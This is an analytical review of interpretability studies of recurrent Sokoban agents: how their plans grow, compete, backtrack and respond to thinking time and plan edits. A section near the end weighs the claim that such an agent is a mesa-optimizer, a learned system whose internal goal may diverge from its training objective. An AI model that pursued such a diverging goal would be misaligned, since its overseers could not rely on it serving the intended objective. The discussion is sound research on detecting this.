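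After one application, activity has spread from b to c and from g to f. After two, the halves meet and the plan is complete. Square e could not become active on the first application because a 3×3 kernel covers only adjacent squares, and both of e's neighbours were still at zero.

Without the stop signals, the path would extend past both ends. The backward part of the kernel would activate square a, as if a box would be pushed from there, and the forward part would activate square h and continue past the target. The team found the same overextension in the trained network when they applied a rightward channel's extension kernels to a finished path. Negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets cancelled it. Similar signals stop paths at walls.

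Turn kernels connect channels for different directions. Suppose a box has to go right from square d to square e and then down. Activity at d in the "right" channel should then produce activity at e in the "down" channel. The same kernel can also extend a path backward around a corner. A box might have reached d from above, so activity at d in the "right" channel can produce activity in the "down" channel at the square above d.

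The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones, so a path tends to run straight for as long as it can and usually turns where straight growth has stopped.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this set of kernels a transition model, meaning a representation of how each action changes the board, because the kernels link a push to the square where the box will be next. The forward and backward pattern appears when they average over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels they plotted between "down" channels did not show it. Averaged kernels from the four other networks they trained have the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of averaging. Still, many connections contribute to extending a path, and they contribute unequally.

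### Why long paths take time

A plan can extend by at most one square per convolution, which limits how quickly it can form. If the encoder has marked the two ends of a path and *n* squares lie between them, growth from one end takes at least *n* kernel applications, and growth from both ends takes at least *n*/2, rounded up. The corridor has four unmarked squares, so it needs two applications when the plan grows from both ends.

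The FAR.AI agent makes nine sequential layer computations per move, so a path could in principle grow by nine squares from each end before the first move. That would be enough for most routes on an 8×8 playing area. In practice, a path grows by only about 7 to 10 squares in four steps, or 36 layer computations, probably because an extension kernel passes on a weakened signal that needs several passes to build up. At this rate, a route of ordinary length can easily have gaps when the agent first acts. Consistent with this, the team left the first five steps out of its probe data because the plan was still forming.

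Neither of the network's faster communication channels removes the limit. A general signal can cross the playing area in nine layer computations, but a path has to go round the walls, so two squares that are close together on the board may be far apart along the route. Pool-and-inject reaches every square on the next tick, but it delivers the same numbers everywhere, so it could signal that a target is free somewhere but not which square comes next on the way to it.

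During thinking steps, the board stays the same, so the extension kernels can keep lengthening the paths they have started. When the agent moves instead, the network has to finish its plan and also update it for the changed board.

Other networks also build up their plans over several steps. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained new recurrent Sokoban agents that make a single pass through their layers for each move. They compared a two-layer and a four-layer agent by using probes to predict each agent's future moves, with thresholds set so that about 93% of predicted moves were correct. At first, the four-layer agent's state contained more of its future moves. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps, and the two agents performed almost identically.

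One would expect this if each layer computation adds a little to the plan and the recurrent state carries the unfinished part forward. But Anokhin and colleagues did not look for extension kernels, so their agents may build plans another way. They also trained versions that carried nothing from one move to the next. With the largest computing budget, these versions kept improving as layers were added, up to 16, whereas the recurrent agents had levelled off by two to four layers.

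### Choosing between two routes

The extension kernels can build several paths for the same box, but the agent can push the box in only one direction at a time. The team studied this conflict on a level with two equally good routes to the target, one down then right, the other right then down.

The encoder made both routes visible by the second tick. At the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels started with similar activations. Short-term path channels for different directions have negative connections to each other, and each direction reinforces itself. This winner-takes-all arrangement turns a small lead in activation into a large one.

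A numerical example shows how. Let *x* and *y* be the activations for "down" and "right" at the box's square, and let each update be

x′ = 1.5x − 0.5y

y′ = 1.5y − 0.5x

with results again cut off at 0 and 1. (The weights are invented for the example.) Subtracting one equation from the other gives x′ − y′ = 2(x − y), so the lead doubles each time, while the total x + y stays the same until a value reaches a limit.

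| Updates | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns drop the negative terms, so both directions rise to the maximum and neither suppresses the other. The team tested the equivalent change in the trained network by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes stayed active, whereas in the intact network "down" had suppressed "right". This is good evidence that those kernels produce the choice, because removing those specific weights removed the effect they were expected to have.

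The network chose "down" because the connection from "down" to itself is slightly stronger than the connection from "right" to itself. Nothing in the level made "down" the better choice. When routes differ in length, the shorter one tends to connect first, which gives it an early advantage.

The choice between the two directions at the box's square settled on the sixth tick, the last one before the agent's second move. The agent had therefore made its first move while both directions were still possible. An early push could commit the agent to a route before the choice had settled.

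The long-term channels are not subject to winner-takes-all, so they can store a later downward push from a square while a push to the right is still due there. The long-term "down" channel continuously signals the short-term "down" channel's output gate, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses that channel's input gate. In the simplified update, a small *i* blocks *u* whatever the output gate is doing, so the short-term "down" channel stays inactive. Once the agent has pushed right, the "right" activity disappears, the input gate opens and the stored move reaches the short-term "down" channel.

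### Backing out of a dead end

When the network extends a path from a target, it can reach a dead end, because the kernels follow open squares whether or not they lead to a box. The network then has to remove part of the path.

The kernels that build a path can also remove it. Convolution is linear, so for any kernel *K* and pattern of activations *x*,

K ∗ (−x) = −(K ∗ x)

A kernel that spreads positive activity to the next square also spreads negative activity there. When the backward kernels extend a path from a target and it hits a dead end, the dead end lies where the box's route would begin. The forward kernels can then carry a negative signal from the dead end towards the target, weakening each square on the way.

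Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20×20 level, far larger than any the agent had trained on. (They read its moves with a small probe in place of the network's final layers.) They labelled three squares on the level D1, D2 and D3:

1. The path grows backward from the target to D1, where it can continue straight up or turn. Straight growth has the larger weights, so winner-takes-all favours going up.
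2. At D2 the path meets a wall and turns, continuing in a "right" channel until it reaches another wall at D3.
3. The output gate is strongly negative on the wall at D3. This makes the "right" channel negative there, and the forward kernels carry the negative signal back towards D2.
4. The signal weakens the "down" activity at D1, and the turn that had lost the competition can now win it.

Slides by Taufeeque and colleagues report that the negative signal at D3 was visible on the second tick of the sixth step, and that a path along the valid route was in place twelve ticks later. The network therefore spends time growing a mistaken branch and then more time removing it.

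To test the explanation, the team forced the activation at D3 to be positive. The network then did not backtrack, and its plan appeared to run through the wall. This links the negative value at one square to the rerouting of a whole path, though the level was chosen to display the mechanism.

A broader test on transitions from 512 levels succeeded in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but 48.9% for short-term ones. Backtracking therefore explains well how long-term channels lose a failed path, but only partly explains how short-term channels do. Part of the gap may be due to the winner-takes-all mechanism, which acts on the short-term channels. Competition from another direction could remove a path there even without a negative signal from the path's end.

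*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from earlier FAR.AI work, describes a simpler precedent for this idea in a recurrent convolutional network trained on 9×9 mazes and then run on a 33×33 one. Positive values spread from the start and the goal, and negative values spread from dead ends. At a junction, the spreading pauses until all but one of the branches have filled. The junction then becomes negative if all the filled branches are negative, and positive otherwise.

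That account comes from watching the network's output over 40 iterations, without testing its weights. The maze task is also much easier, because each maze has exactly one path between any two squares. The network never has to choose between routes, and ruling out a dead end can't remove a good route. In Sokoban, several routes may be open, and a route for a box is useless if the player can't get behind the box to push it.

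### From a box's path to the player's next move

In the corridor, the box's completed path covers squares b to g. The player has to stand one square to the left of the box for each push, so the player's path covers a to f. The network converts the box's path into the player's with kernels that copy a box-movement channel into an agent-movement channel and shift it by one square.

The team shows this for downward pushes, where the player stands above the box and the copy moves up by one square. The "down" channel for boxes uses negative values. The kernels pass these to both the output gate and *u*. Multiplying the two negative numbers gives the positive values that the agent's "down" channel uses. Weights of opposite sign at the lower corners of the kernel help pick a single path when several run side by side.

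Agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find the walks between pushes. These walks start at the player and stop at boxes.

The next-action channels, one for each direction, then pick out the move on the player's current square. On the first tick of a step, another channel detects the player and adds positive activity at that square. Each agent-movement channel adds to the next-action channel for its own direction and subtracts from the others. By the second tick, the next-action channel for the correct direction is strongly active at the player's square. In the corridor, this is the "right" channel at square a.

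Pooling then spreads this result across the board, and the final layers read it after the third tick. This order suggests that changes to the plan late in a step can usually affect only later moves. The team found the forget gate important only in the next-action channels, because they build up their activity in the cell state.

After the push, the player is on b and the box is on c. The plan should now cover only c to g for the box and b to f for the player, so the network has to erase the first square of each path. The encoder does this when it receives the new board, because many of its merged kernels respond to the player or a box with the opposite sign to that of the path channel they feed, which cancels the move just made. The stop signals, now one square further along, keep the extension kernels from filling in the erased squares again.

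### Gaps in the account

The evidence is stronger for winner-takes-all, which the team confirmed by removing weights, and backtracking, which it confirmed by changing an activation, than for the rest of the mechanism. The team's account of the turn kernels, the copying of box paths and the erasing of old moves relies more on the shape of the weights and on which channels contribute most to which gates. This evidence is reasonable when the pattern is clear, but it does not show how much the agent's play depends on each of these parts.

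The largest gap concerns the order in which the agent moves boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how or when it switches. The extension kernels build a path for each box separately, and the long-term channels can store a later push. Neither determines which box the player should approach next, although on many levels that choice decides whether the agent succeeds.

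The agent's choice of route can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the player by one square, sometimes makes the agent pick a different plan that is no better. The winner-takes-all mechanism partly explains this, because it enlarges small differences, so a slight change would be enough to decide between two nearly tied routes. It does not explain why a particular detail favours one route over another.

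Some of these influences may come from channels the team could not label. The team suspects that these channels hold rules of thumb for choosing moves, because they sometimes matter and seem to be active on harder levels, although it describes them in its catalogue as "not very useful". Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every open direction, as long as the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Nobody has yet found the weights that guide paths this way.

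## Whether forming such plans counts as search

The two teams reached different conclusions about whether a network that grows several paths, prunes some and keeps one is searching, though this seems to be what a search program does. Bush and colleagues concluded that the Cambridge agent plans by a learned form of search. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their first paper, concluded that the FAR.AI agent probably does not search. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "search" means.

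### What the definitions require

For Bush and colleagues, a plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it does three things:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. It takes them into account when it acts.

Unlike definitions that require an explicit model of the environment, this one accepts any method of predicting consequences.

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as the sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans can be partial and the evaluation rough, but the network has to represent competing plans and choose among them.

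Behaviour alone cannot establish planning or search under these definitions, though it can under the behaviourist approach of Guez and colleagues. The Cambridge definition requires researchers to see a plan change inside the network and show that it changed because of the plan's consequences. The FAR.AI definition of search requires them to find at least two plans and something that ranks them. The table applies both definitions to imaginary agents.

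| How the agent chooses its route | Does it plan? (Cambridge definition) | Does it search? (FAR.AI definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to each position, with no record of later moves | No | No |
| Builds one route and follows it | No | No |
| Builds one route and repairs it if it would fail | Yes | No |
| Builds several routes and follows the one with the best predicted outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Grows several routes at once and follows whichever reaches the target first | Unclear | Unclear |

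The last row is unclear because it describes something close to breadth-first search, which checks every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This finds a shortest solution without giving any plan a value. A strict reading of the FAR.AI definition would therefore exclude a standard textbook search algorithm, which seems wrong. On a looser reading, the order in which routes arrive can serve as the evaluation. The choice matters because the FAR.AI agent's paths grow similarly.

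### Plans that change before the agent acts

The Cambridge evidence for evaluation comes from boards on which the decoded plan improves. Bush and colleagues show five levels on which a longer route replaces one that would have failed. On one of them, the arrows decoded after the first tick take the upper-left box down into a corridor and along it to a target. No wall blocks this route, but the box would plug the corridor as soon as it entered. The player could not then reach the left side of the box to push it along, or get to another box and target. Within the first two steps, the arrows switch to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

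On the other four levels, the bad route includes a push the player cannot make, for instance because the player cannot get below the box to push it up. A network might rule out such pushes with a local rule, such as never planning an upward push from a square with a wall below it. Avoiding the plugged corridor is harder to explain with a local rule, because the problem there is that part of the board would become unreachable.

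On another five levels, the plan sends two boxes to the same target. On one of these, the upper-left box can reach only the leftmost target, but for three ticks the plan sends both left-hand boxes there. The lower-left box's route then changes to a different target. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent has learned that a target holds only one box. They point to two of the five levels where only one of the two boxes can go to another target. A network that dropped one of the two routes at random would make the right choice on both levels a quarter of the time, so these cases alone are not strong evidence.

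The probes show only that the arrows changed. Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" a route is infeasible, but either backtracking from a dead end or suppressing the weaker of two directions could sometimes produce the same sequence of boards. They also built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and chose the examples to illustrate each pattern. It would be more convincing to count, on ordinary Boxoban levels, how often the first decoded plan would fail and how often the agent repairs it before an irreversible push.

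The network also forms plans on boards with no player. The probes still decode connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues take as evidence of a general procedure for linking the two. But this result also suggests that the network can build a route without checking whether a player could carry it out. On some of these boards the plan later disappears, and the team could not explain why.

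The Cambridge team also changed the walls during play. On five levels, it blocked the agent's planned route with a new wall after the first step, and the agent formed a different plan each time. On five others, it removed a wall to open a better route. The agent switched to the new route on three of these and kept its old plan on two.

The difference makes sense if the agent is better at repairing a broken plan than at finding a better one. Adding a wall blocks the existing path, while removing a wall leaves it intact. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching for others. That would be compatible with search, since many search programs stop once they have a solution. Alternatively, an established path may suppress a new one before it can develop.

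Timing may also matter. The agent responded in both cases where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the only case where it disappeared after the third. However, the published boards cover only the first six steps, so they would not show a later change of plan.

Du and Chung (2026) partly check the Cambridge findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Chung also co-wrote the original study. They gave a group of AI research agents the original study's question and a trained Sokoban agent, but withheld the results and turned off web access. On average, the group recovered 75.8% of the original paper's 11 main findings. It did better at decoding future moves than at explaining how plans form and change, and it did not find that plans grow from both ends.

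This is only weak evidence against the Cambridge team's interpretation. Du and Chung report that their agents generally struggled to move from decoding to deeper explanations. They also scored the agents on agreement with the original paper, so a sound result that contradicted it would have scored no points. The agreement is also not fully independent, because the language models behind the agents may have been trained on the paper.

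### Looking for values and comparisons

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI looked for signs that their agent compares plans and found few. They listed the absence of explicit search among their findings but marked it "low confidence", and wrote that most of their other evidence was compatible with search.

If the agent ranks plans by value, its activations should contain a separate value for each plan. The team trained linear probes to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. Probes that used activations from the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer.

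As Taufeeque and colleagues suggest, the probes probably succeed by indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on, which almost determines the value. Probes that used only each channel's average over the board did almost as well, at 95.2% to 99.5%, and an average can act as a count. For example, if a channel is 1 on 12 of 100 squares and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.12.

To see why, suppose that one box is left and the agent will finish in *n* steps. The last box and the completed level are worth 11 points, so the discounted value is

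11 × 0.97^(n−1) − 0.1 × (1 − 0.97^n) / 0.03

The value of a plan of length *n* is about 7.5 for *n* = 10 and 2.6 for *n* = 30. A network that has already settled on a plan can therefore estimate the plan's value from its length, without comparing it with other plans.

The researchers also trained value probes on single squares, which might have picked up different values along different routes. These probes explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance, but the researchers saw no sign of separate values for separate plans when they inspected the outputs on game boards.

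However, every square had the same training label, the critic's value for the whole position, so this training would not teach a probe to find the value of a route that the agent later rejected. A better test would use levels with two routes. Experimenters could edit the agent's plan to follow each route in turn, record the critic's output for both, and train a probe to predict the two values from the agent's unedited internal state before it chooses a route.

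The team's other test compared the agent with A\*, the search algorithm the team had used to find optimal solutions. A\* repeatedly expands the position with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The team estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. If the agent searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* has to expand more positions, but the two were at most weakly related.

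This is evidence against a search that examines one position after another, but a parallel search could produce the same result. Suppose there are three plausible pushes at every position and the solution takes ten pushes. A program working forward from the start might have to follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while one working from both ends would follow about 2 × 3⁵ = 486. A network that extended every branch from both ends at once would need only five rounds, however many branches there were. Its thinking time would depend on the solution's length, and the levels on which the FAR.AI agent needs more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions. Bush and colleagues point out that standard planners extend one node at a time, whereas convolutions let a DRC extend several paths together.

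The FAR.AI team also found no evidence that the agent holds several plans at the same time. In one Sokoban level, the box-move probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, and later predicted a different route. But the probe outputs only one direction per square, so it could not show two routes leaving the same box in different directions.

### Competing paths and the longer route

Path channels do not have this limitation, because many of them represent a single direction. On the level with two equally good routes, the FAR.AI group could see both paths at once before a winner-takes-all mechanism left only one. The group's later study therefore found the competing plans that were missing from its earlier paper. An early version of the later study had "learned search" and "value function" in its title, but the title that Taufeeque and colleagues published mentions only planning.

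An appendix to the later study lists four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding what to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has counterparts to these. For the value function, the most disputed of the four, they compare path-channel activations to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given position. Targets increase these activations and obstacles reduce them, and the direction with the stronger activation usually wins.

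The authors also note that a Q function trained on the game's rewards should give longer routes lower values, but the path-channel activations do not appear to do so. The agent instead favours short routes because they connect sooner.

For example, if each kernel application extends a path by one square from each marked end, a route of seven pushes connects after three applications and a route of 13 pushes after six.

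The team tested this explanation on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares from a box to its target. It wrote partly finished versions of both routes into the network's starting hidden state and varied how much was left to fill in.

| Squares left on the 13-square route | Squares left on the 7-square route | Route the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

Taufeeque and colleagues write in their discussion that the agent's choice depends on which path connects to the target first. The result with three squares left on the longer route fits this. But when both routes had two squares left, both reached the target, and the agent chose the longer one because its activation was stronger on arrival. The choice therefore depends on signal strength as well as timing. To isolate timing, the team could match the strengths of the two paths and leave two squares on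 the longer route and three on the shorter one.

The longer route is worse under the training reward because its six extra pushes add 0.6 points in step penalties and shrink every later reward by about 17%. An agent that compared the two routes by expected reward should have preferred the shorter one from either starting state. The test shows that path activations can favour a route for reasons unrelated to its outcome, but it covers only one level and an artificial starting state, so it does not show that the agent often makes this mistake.

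On the looser reading of the FAR.AI definition, the agent searches for routes. It grows competing paths and keeps one, using a rule that usually favours the shorter route. The rule is less reliable than breadth-first search, which always examines shorter paths before longer ones. The evidence doesn't establish search on the strict reading, because nobody has shown that the network compares the predicted outcomes of its plans.

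### Two boxes and one target

A search-based Sokoban program usually considers the positions of all the boxes together, since moving one can block another. The FAR.AI network instead builds a path for each box separately.

This may help explain why, in one Sokoban level, the agent keeps swapping two boxes on the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the swapping to Sussman's anomaly, a problem Gerald Sussman described in 1973 for planners that handle goals one at a time.

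In the standard version of the problem, block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. A planner that first puts A on B has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to move both of them to free A. The planner needs to interleave the steps for the two goals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

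In Sokoban, the rewards and penalties for swapping the boxes cancel out, so the step penalties make the loop a net loss. A search that looked far enough ahead would find that the agent returns to an earlier position with less reward. But a search with a short horizon could also get stuck in the loop, so this failure does not rule out search in general.

The team reports that the agent usually handles dependencies between boxes, so the network must have some way of coordinating their routes. Winner-takes-all competition between directions at a single square is not enough, because two boxes can approach a target through different squares.

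### The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, in work on the risk that a system trained for one goal might pursue another. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their study shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, with the FAR.AI agent as an example. In their slides, they also call the agent a concrete example, though they describe what they found as only "sort of a value function".

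They base the claim on the agent's internal planning and on the value function they see in its path channels. They argue that this value function differs from the training reward because it omits the step penalty, a mismatch they consider benign.

The claim depends on the agent being an optimizer. The slides define optimization, like search, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues similarly call a system an optimizer only if it searches for options that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A sceptic could accept that the FAR.AI agent has plans and chooses between paths, but still ask where it represents the objective.

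Path activation is a doubtful candidate, since it favoured the route with the worse outcome in the two-route test. The encoder starts paths at targets simply because its weights respond to target pixels. The network could therefore have learned a procedure for connecting boxes to targets without representing filled targets as a goal.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls FAR.AI's earlier maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. It adds that the range of possible goals is too limited for the network to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Nobody has shown that the Sokoban agent's planning procedure can serve a wider range of goals.

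The missing step penalty is also only weak evidence that the agent has a goal different from its training objective. Shorter paths usually connect first, so the network may be using connection order as an imperfect way to pursue that objective. The evidence would be stronger if the agent consistently followed path activation on ordinary levels where expected reward favours a different route. So far, the team has shown such a conflict only after editing the hidden state.

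Experimenters could also try to change the goal directly. The FAR.AI agent has channels that mark targets, and experimenters could edit these to mark an empty square as a target and unmark a real one. They would have to repeat the edit at every tick, because the encoder keeps supplying the real positions. If the network then built routes to the false target, discarded those that would fail and chose among the rest, this would be good evidence that its planning uses a goal that researchers can locate and change. The earlier next-target edits do not test this, because they were meant only to change which real target the agent would fill next.

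## Whether better plans explain the benefit of extra time

Six thinking steps raise the FAR.AI agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, and they also give its plan time to grow. The agent may solve the extra levels because the added time improves its represented plan. Taufeeque and colleagues are "moderately confident" that extra time helps by letting the network develop its plan until it finds a less short-sighted solution. Bush and colleagues write that plan refinement helps explain why DRCs do better after thinking steps.

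This explanation treats the plan as a mediator, meaning that extra time changes the plan and the changed plan then produces the benefit. Researchers would have to show that thinking steps improve the plan and that better plans lead to more solved levels. But both could be true even if better plans were not the reason for the gain.

Suppose an agent solves 77 of 100 levels without thinking steps and 82 with them. On the 77 levels it already solved, thinking lengthens its plan. On the five newly solved levels, the plan stays the same, but the thinking steps complete a separate map of squares where boxes get stuck, and this map prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable. Experimenters could also get the agent to solve those five levels by writing a correct plan into its state. In this example, thinking improves plans and better plans would let the agent solve more levels, but the entire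 gain comes from the map.

### Plans during thinking steps

Bush and colleagues made the Cambridge agent stay still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks in each. They applied their 1×1 probes after every tick. The probes' macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both box moves and agent moves. The score also rose during thinking steps in the group's DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) agents.

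The FAR.AI team found the same rise with its box-move probe. It also measured the plan's length by counting the squares with a predicted push and by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes, and both measures grew. The chains are the better measure because scattered arrows can raise the square count without forming a route. The smaller DRC(1,1) improved too, though its F1 score was about 60%, compared with 84% for the FAR.AI agent.

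The F1 score measures how well the plan matches what the agent goes on to do, including its mistakes, although Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. Checking whether each decoded route is legal and leads to a target of its own would measure quality better.

Some of the rise may also come from the probes. The Cambridge team trained its probes only on states from the last tick of a step, and most of those states came from well into an episode. The FAR.AI team left out the first five steps. If the network stores its plan in a slightly different form during the first few ticks, these probes would make the early plan look worse than it is. Training a separate probe for each tick would deal with this.

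Plans also improve during ordinary play, as they did in the agents that Anokhin and colleagues trained. Thinking steps may therefore give an agent much the same plan it would have reached during play, but before it makes any harmful moves. This fits the FAR.AI agent's play on the levels that it solves only with thinking steps. Without them, it puts its first box on a target about four steps too early.

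### Plans during pacing

If the FAR.AI agent uses pacing as thinking time, its plan should improve while it paces. Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-move probe to compare steps inside cycles with steps outside them. Plans change a lot during a level, so they paired each cycle step with a step from another episode at the same point in time.

| Measure | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
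| F1 score at the start, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Rise in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Rise in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

Taufeeque and colleagues summarise this as plans changing 60% faster during cycles. The averages differ by more than their margins of error, but the distributions for individual steps overlap. They take the overlap as a sign that some cycles are accidental.

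The lower starting score may account for the faster improvement. A plan that scores 51.1% has 48.9 points left to gain, while one that scores 68.1% has only 31.9. On hard levels, plans gain 2.0% of the remaining points per step during cycles and 1.9% outside them. We would see almost exactly these figures if the plan closed a fixed fraction of the gap at every step, whether or not the agent was pacing.

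Box pushes may confound the comparison of plan lengths. The agent touches no boxes during a cycle, but outside cycles it sometimes pushes one, and each push normally removes a square from the plan. Plans grow by 0.66 squares per step more during cycles than outside them, so the removed squares would explain the whole difference if two thirds of the steps outside cycles were pushes. The real share may well be smaller. Comparing cycles only with steps on which the agent walks without pushing would show whether pushes explain the difference.

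The low score at the start of cycles is more interesting than the speed of improvement because it suggests that the agent tends to pace when its plan is unsettled, which is when extra time should be most useful. However, the team matched steps by time, not by level difficulty. Difficult levels could cause both poor early plans and more pacing, without one leading to the other.

The finding that plans develop while the agent paces still holds, but pacing may improve the plan no more than any other step does. If so, its advantage would be that the agent makes no irreversible pushes in the meantime.

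### Corridors of different lengths

The best evidence connecting time, plans and success comes from levels that Bush and colleagues built for the purpose. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance, and a box and a target at the far end. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box next to it and the agent beside that box. The obvious first move is to push the nearby box onto the nearby target, but this blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box at the far end. To solve the level, the agent has to push the nearby box out of the way first.

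The team made versions of each design with corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, then rotated and reflected them. The table shows how many thinking steps the Cambridge agent needed to solve at least half the levels of each length. The last column includes the three ticks the agent always runs before moving.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
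| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(When reporting the results, the paper gives the second length as 4, but its description of the levels gives 6. It also counts 80 levels of each length, whereas eight designs in eight orientations would make 64. Neither slip affects the trend.)

The trend would be expected if a plan must extend back along the corridor before the agent can tell that the entrance must stay open, and the decoded plans show this happening. In five levels with corridors of length 14, the plan after the third tick has the agent step straight into the nearby box and push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, a path for the agent extends backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes and the agent pushes the box aside. The agent fails all five levels without thinking steps and solves all five after five thinking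 steps.

These levels are also better evidence against a fixed warm-up period than the FAR.AI results on ordinary levels, where longer solutions correlate with longer thinking times. Ordinary levels with longer solutions can differ in many other ways, but in these levels the layout around the first move stays much the same and mainly the corridor's length changes. If a network only needed a few passes for its state to settle, it should need the same number for every corridor length.

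The speed is roughly what we would expect from the FAR.AI agent's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that agent's path activation spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within four steps. The Cambridge agent handles a corridor of length 14 after the same number of steps, three for thinking and one that produces its first move. That is farther than the FAR.AI agent's paths grow from one end in four steps, and at the bottom of the range of 14 to 20 squares they cover when growing from both ends.

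The comparison is rough because the FAR.AI figure comes from box paths on one 20×20 level, while the corridor results concern paths for the agent in a different network. Still, the agreement makes it plausible that both networks extend plans in a similar way, by a few squares per step.

The corridor levels don't rule out one other explanation. A signal that indicated only unfinished work in the corridor could spread back along it at the same speed and stop the agent from blocking the entrance. The agent would then need longer for longer corridors even if it had no planned sequence of moves. The decoded arrows make a plan more likely, since they give a direction for each square and change before the agent acts. But they might accompany such a signal without causing the change in the agent's first move. To test whether the plan causes that change, experimenters have to edit the plan directly.

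### Rescuing levels by editing the plan

Bush and colleagues did this on a similar set of 200 levels, which they call Cutoff levels. They designed 25 levels with corridors of various lengths and made eight versions of each. The Cambridge agent solves none of them without thinking steps but the vast majority with enough of them. The team asked whether editing the plan could replace the extra time.

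The edits used the vectors from the 1×1 probes, as in the shortcut experiments. There were three versions:

- An agent-only edit marked the entrance square with the direction in which the agent would step into the corridor.
- A box-only edit marked the nearby box's square with the direction that would push the box out of the way.
- A combined edit did both.

The team repeated each edit at every tick until the agent moved the nearby box. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level.

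With the edits, the agent solved levels it otherwise fails, although the paper shows the success rates only in a graph. In the second layer, the agent-only edit was highly successful, while the box-only edit did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box-only edit worked much better than the agent-only one. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in the second layer or between the second and third. If it represents that the agent must step through the entrance, it could rule out a box there.

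The agent-only edit is more revealing than the box-only edit, which gives the network the correct push and so mainly shows that the agent will follow a good plan if it has one. The agent-only edit supplies only what the plan would contain at the entrance once it had grown back along the whole corridor. The network still produces the right push for the nearby box, although the edit doesn't specify it. The probes show a similar change during thinking steps.

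An edit might also help the agent solve a level it would otherwise fail by causing a delay. If the edit made the agent wait a few steps before pushing the box, the network would get extra passes and could complete its plan in the usual way. The edit would then have provided extra time instead of replacing it. Random vectors partly control for this, because they should also cause delays. A simpler check would be to count the steps before the first push and exclude levels on which the agent waited.

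Even if the edits work as intended, they show only that a better plan is enough for the agent to solve these levels. Thinking steps could help through a different change that is also enough. The Cutoff results are some evidence that thinking steps do help by improving the plan, because the edit resembles a change that they are known to make. However, the resemblance is between decoded plans, and thinking steps also change much else in the network's state.

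### Wavering without a signal to wait

Editing the FAR.AI agent's plan can also remove the need for extra steps. On the level with two equally good paths, the agent wavers without an edit, but writing either path into its state on the first step was enough to stop the wavering.

In this case, the wasted steps probably came from an unsettled plan, since settling the plan removed them. That supports the idea that pacing and poor plans are connected. However, the agent reaches the target with or without the edit, so the edit only saved steps. This evidence also comes from a single level, built to have two equal paths.

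The agent can waver without an internal signal that it needs more time. The FAR.AI team's closest test for such a signal was a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe's F1 score was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

The probe did find some information. Always answering yes gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of steps that are in cycles, so its F1 score of 12.8% implies that about 7% of steps were in cycles. If the probe's precision and recall were equal, it would be right about 31% of the time when it answered yes, more than four times the base rate. This is weak evidence of a representation.

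The probe's training data were also poorly suited to the question. Like the data for the team's other probes, they excluded the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles start. The remaining cycles came later, on hard levels, where the agent often circles because it has already lost. A probe trained on them could easily miss a signal that operates only at the start of an episode.

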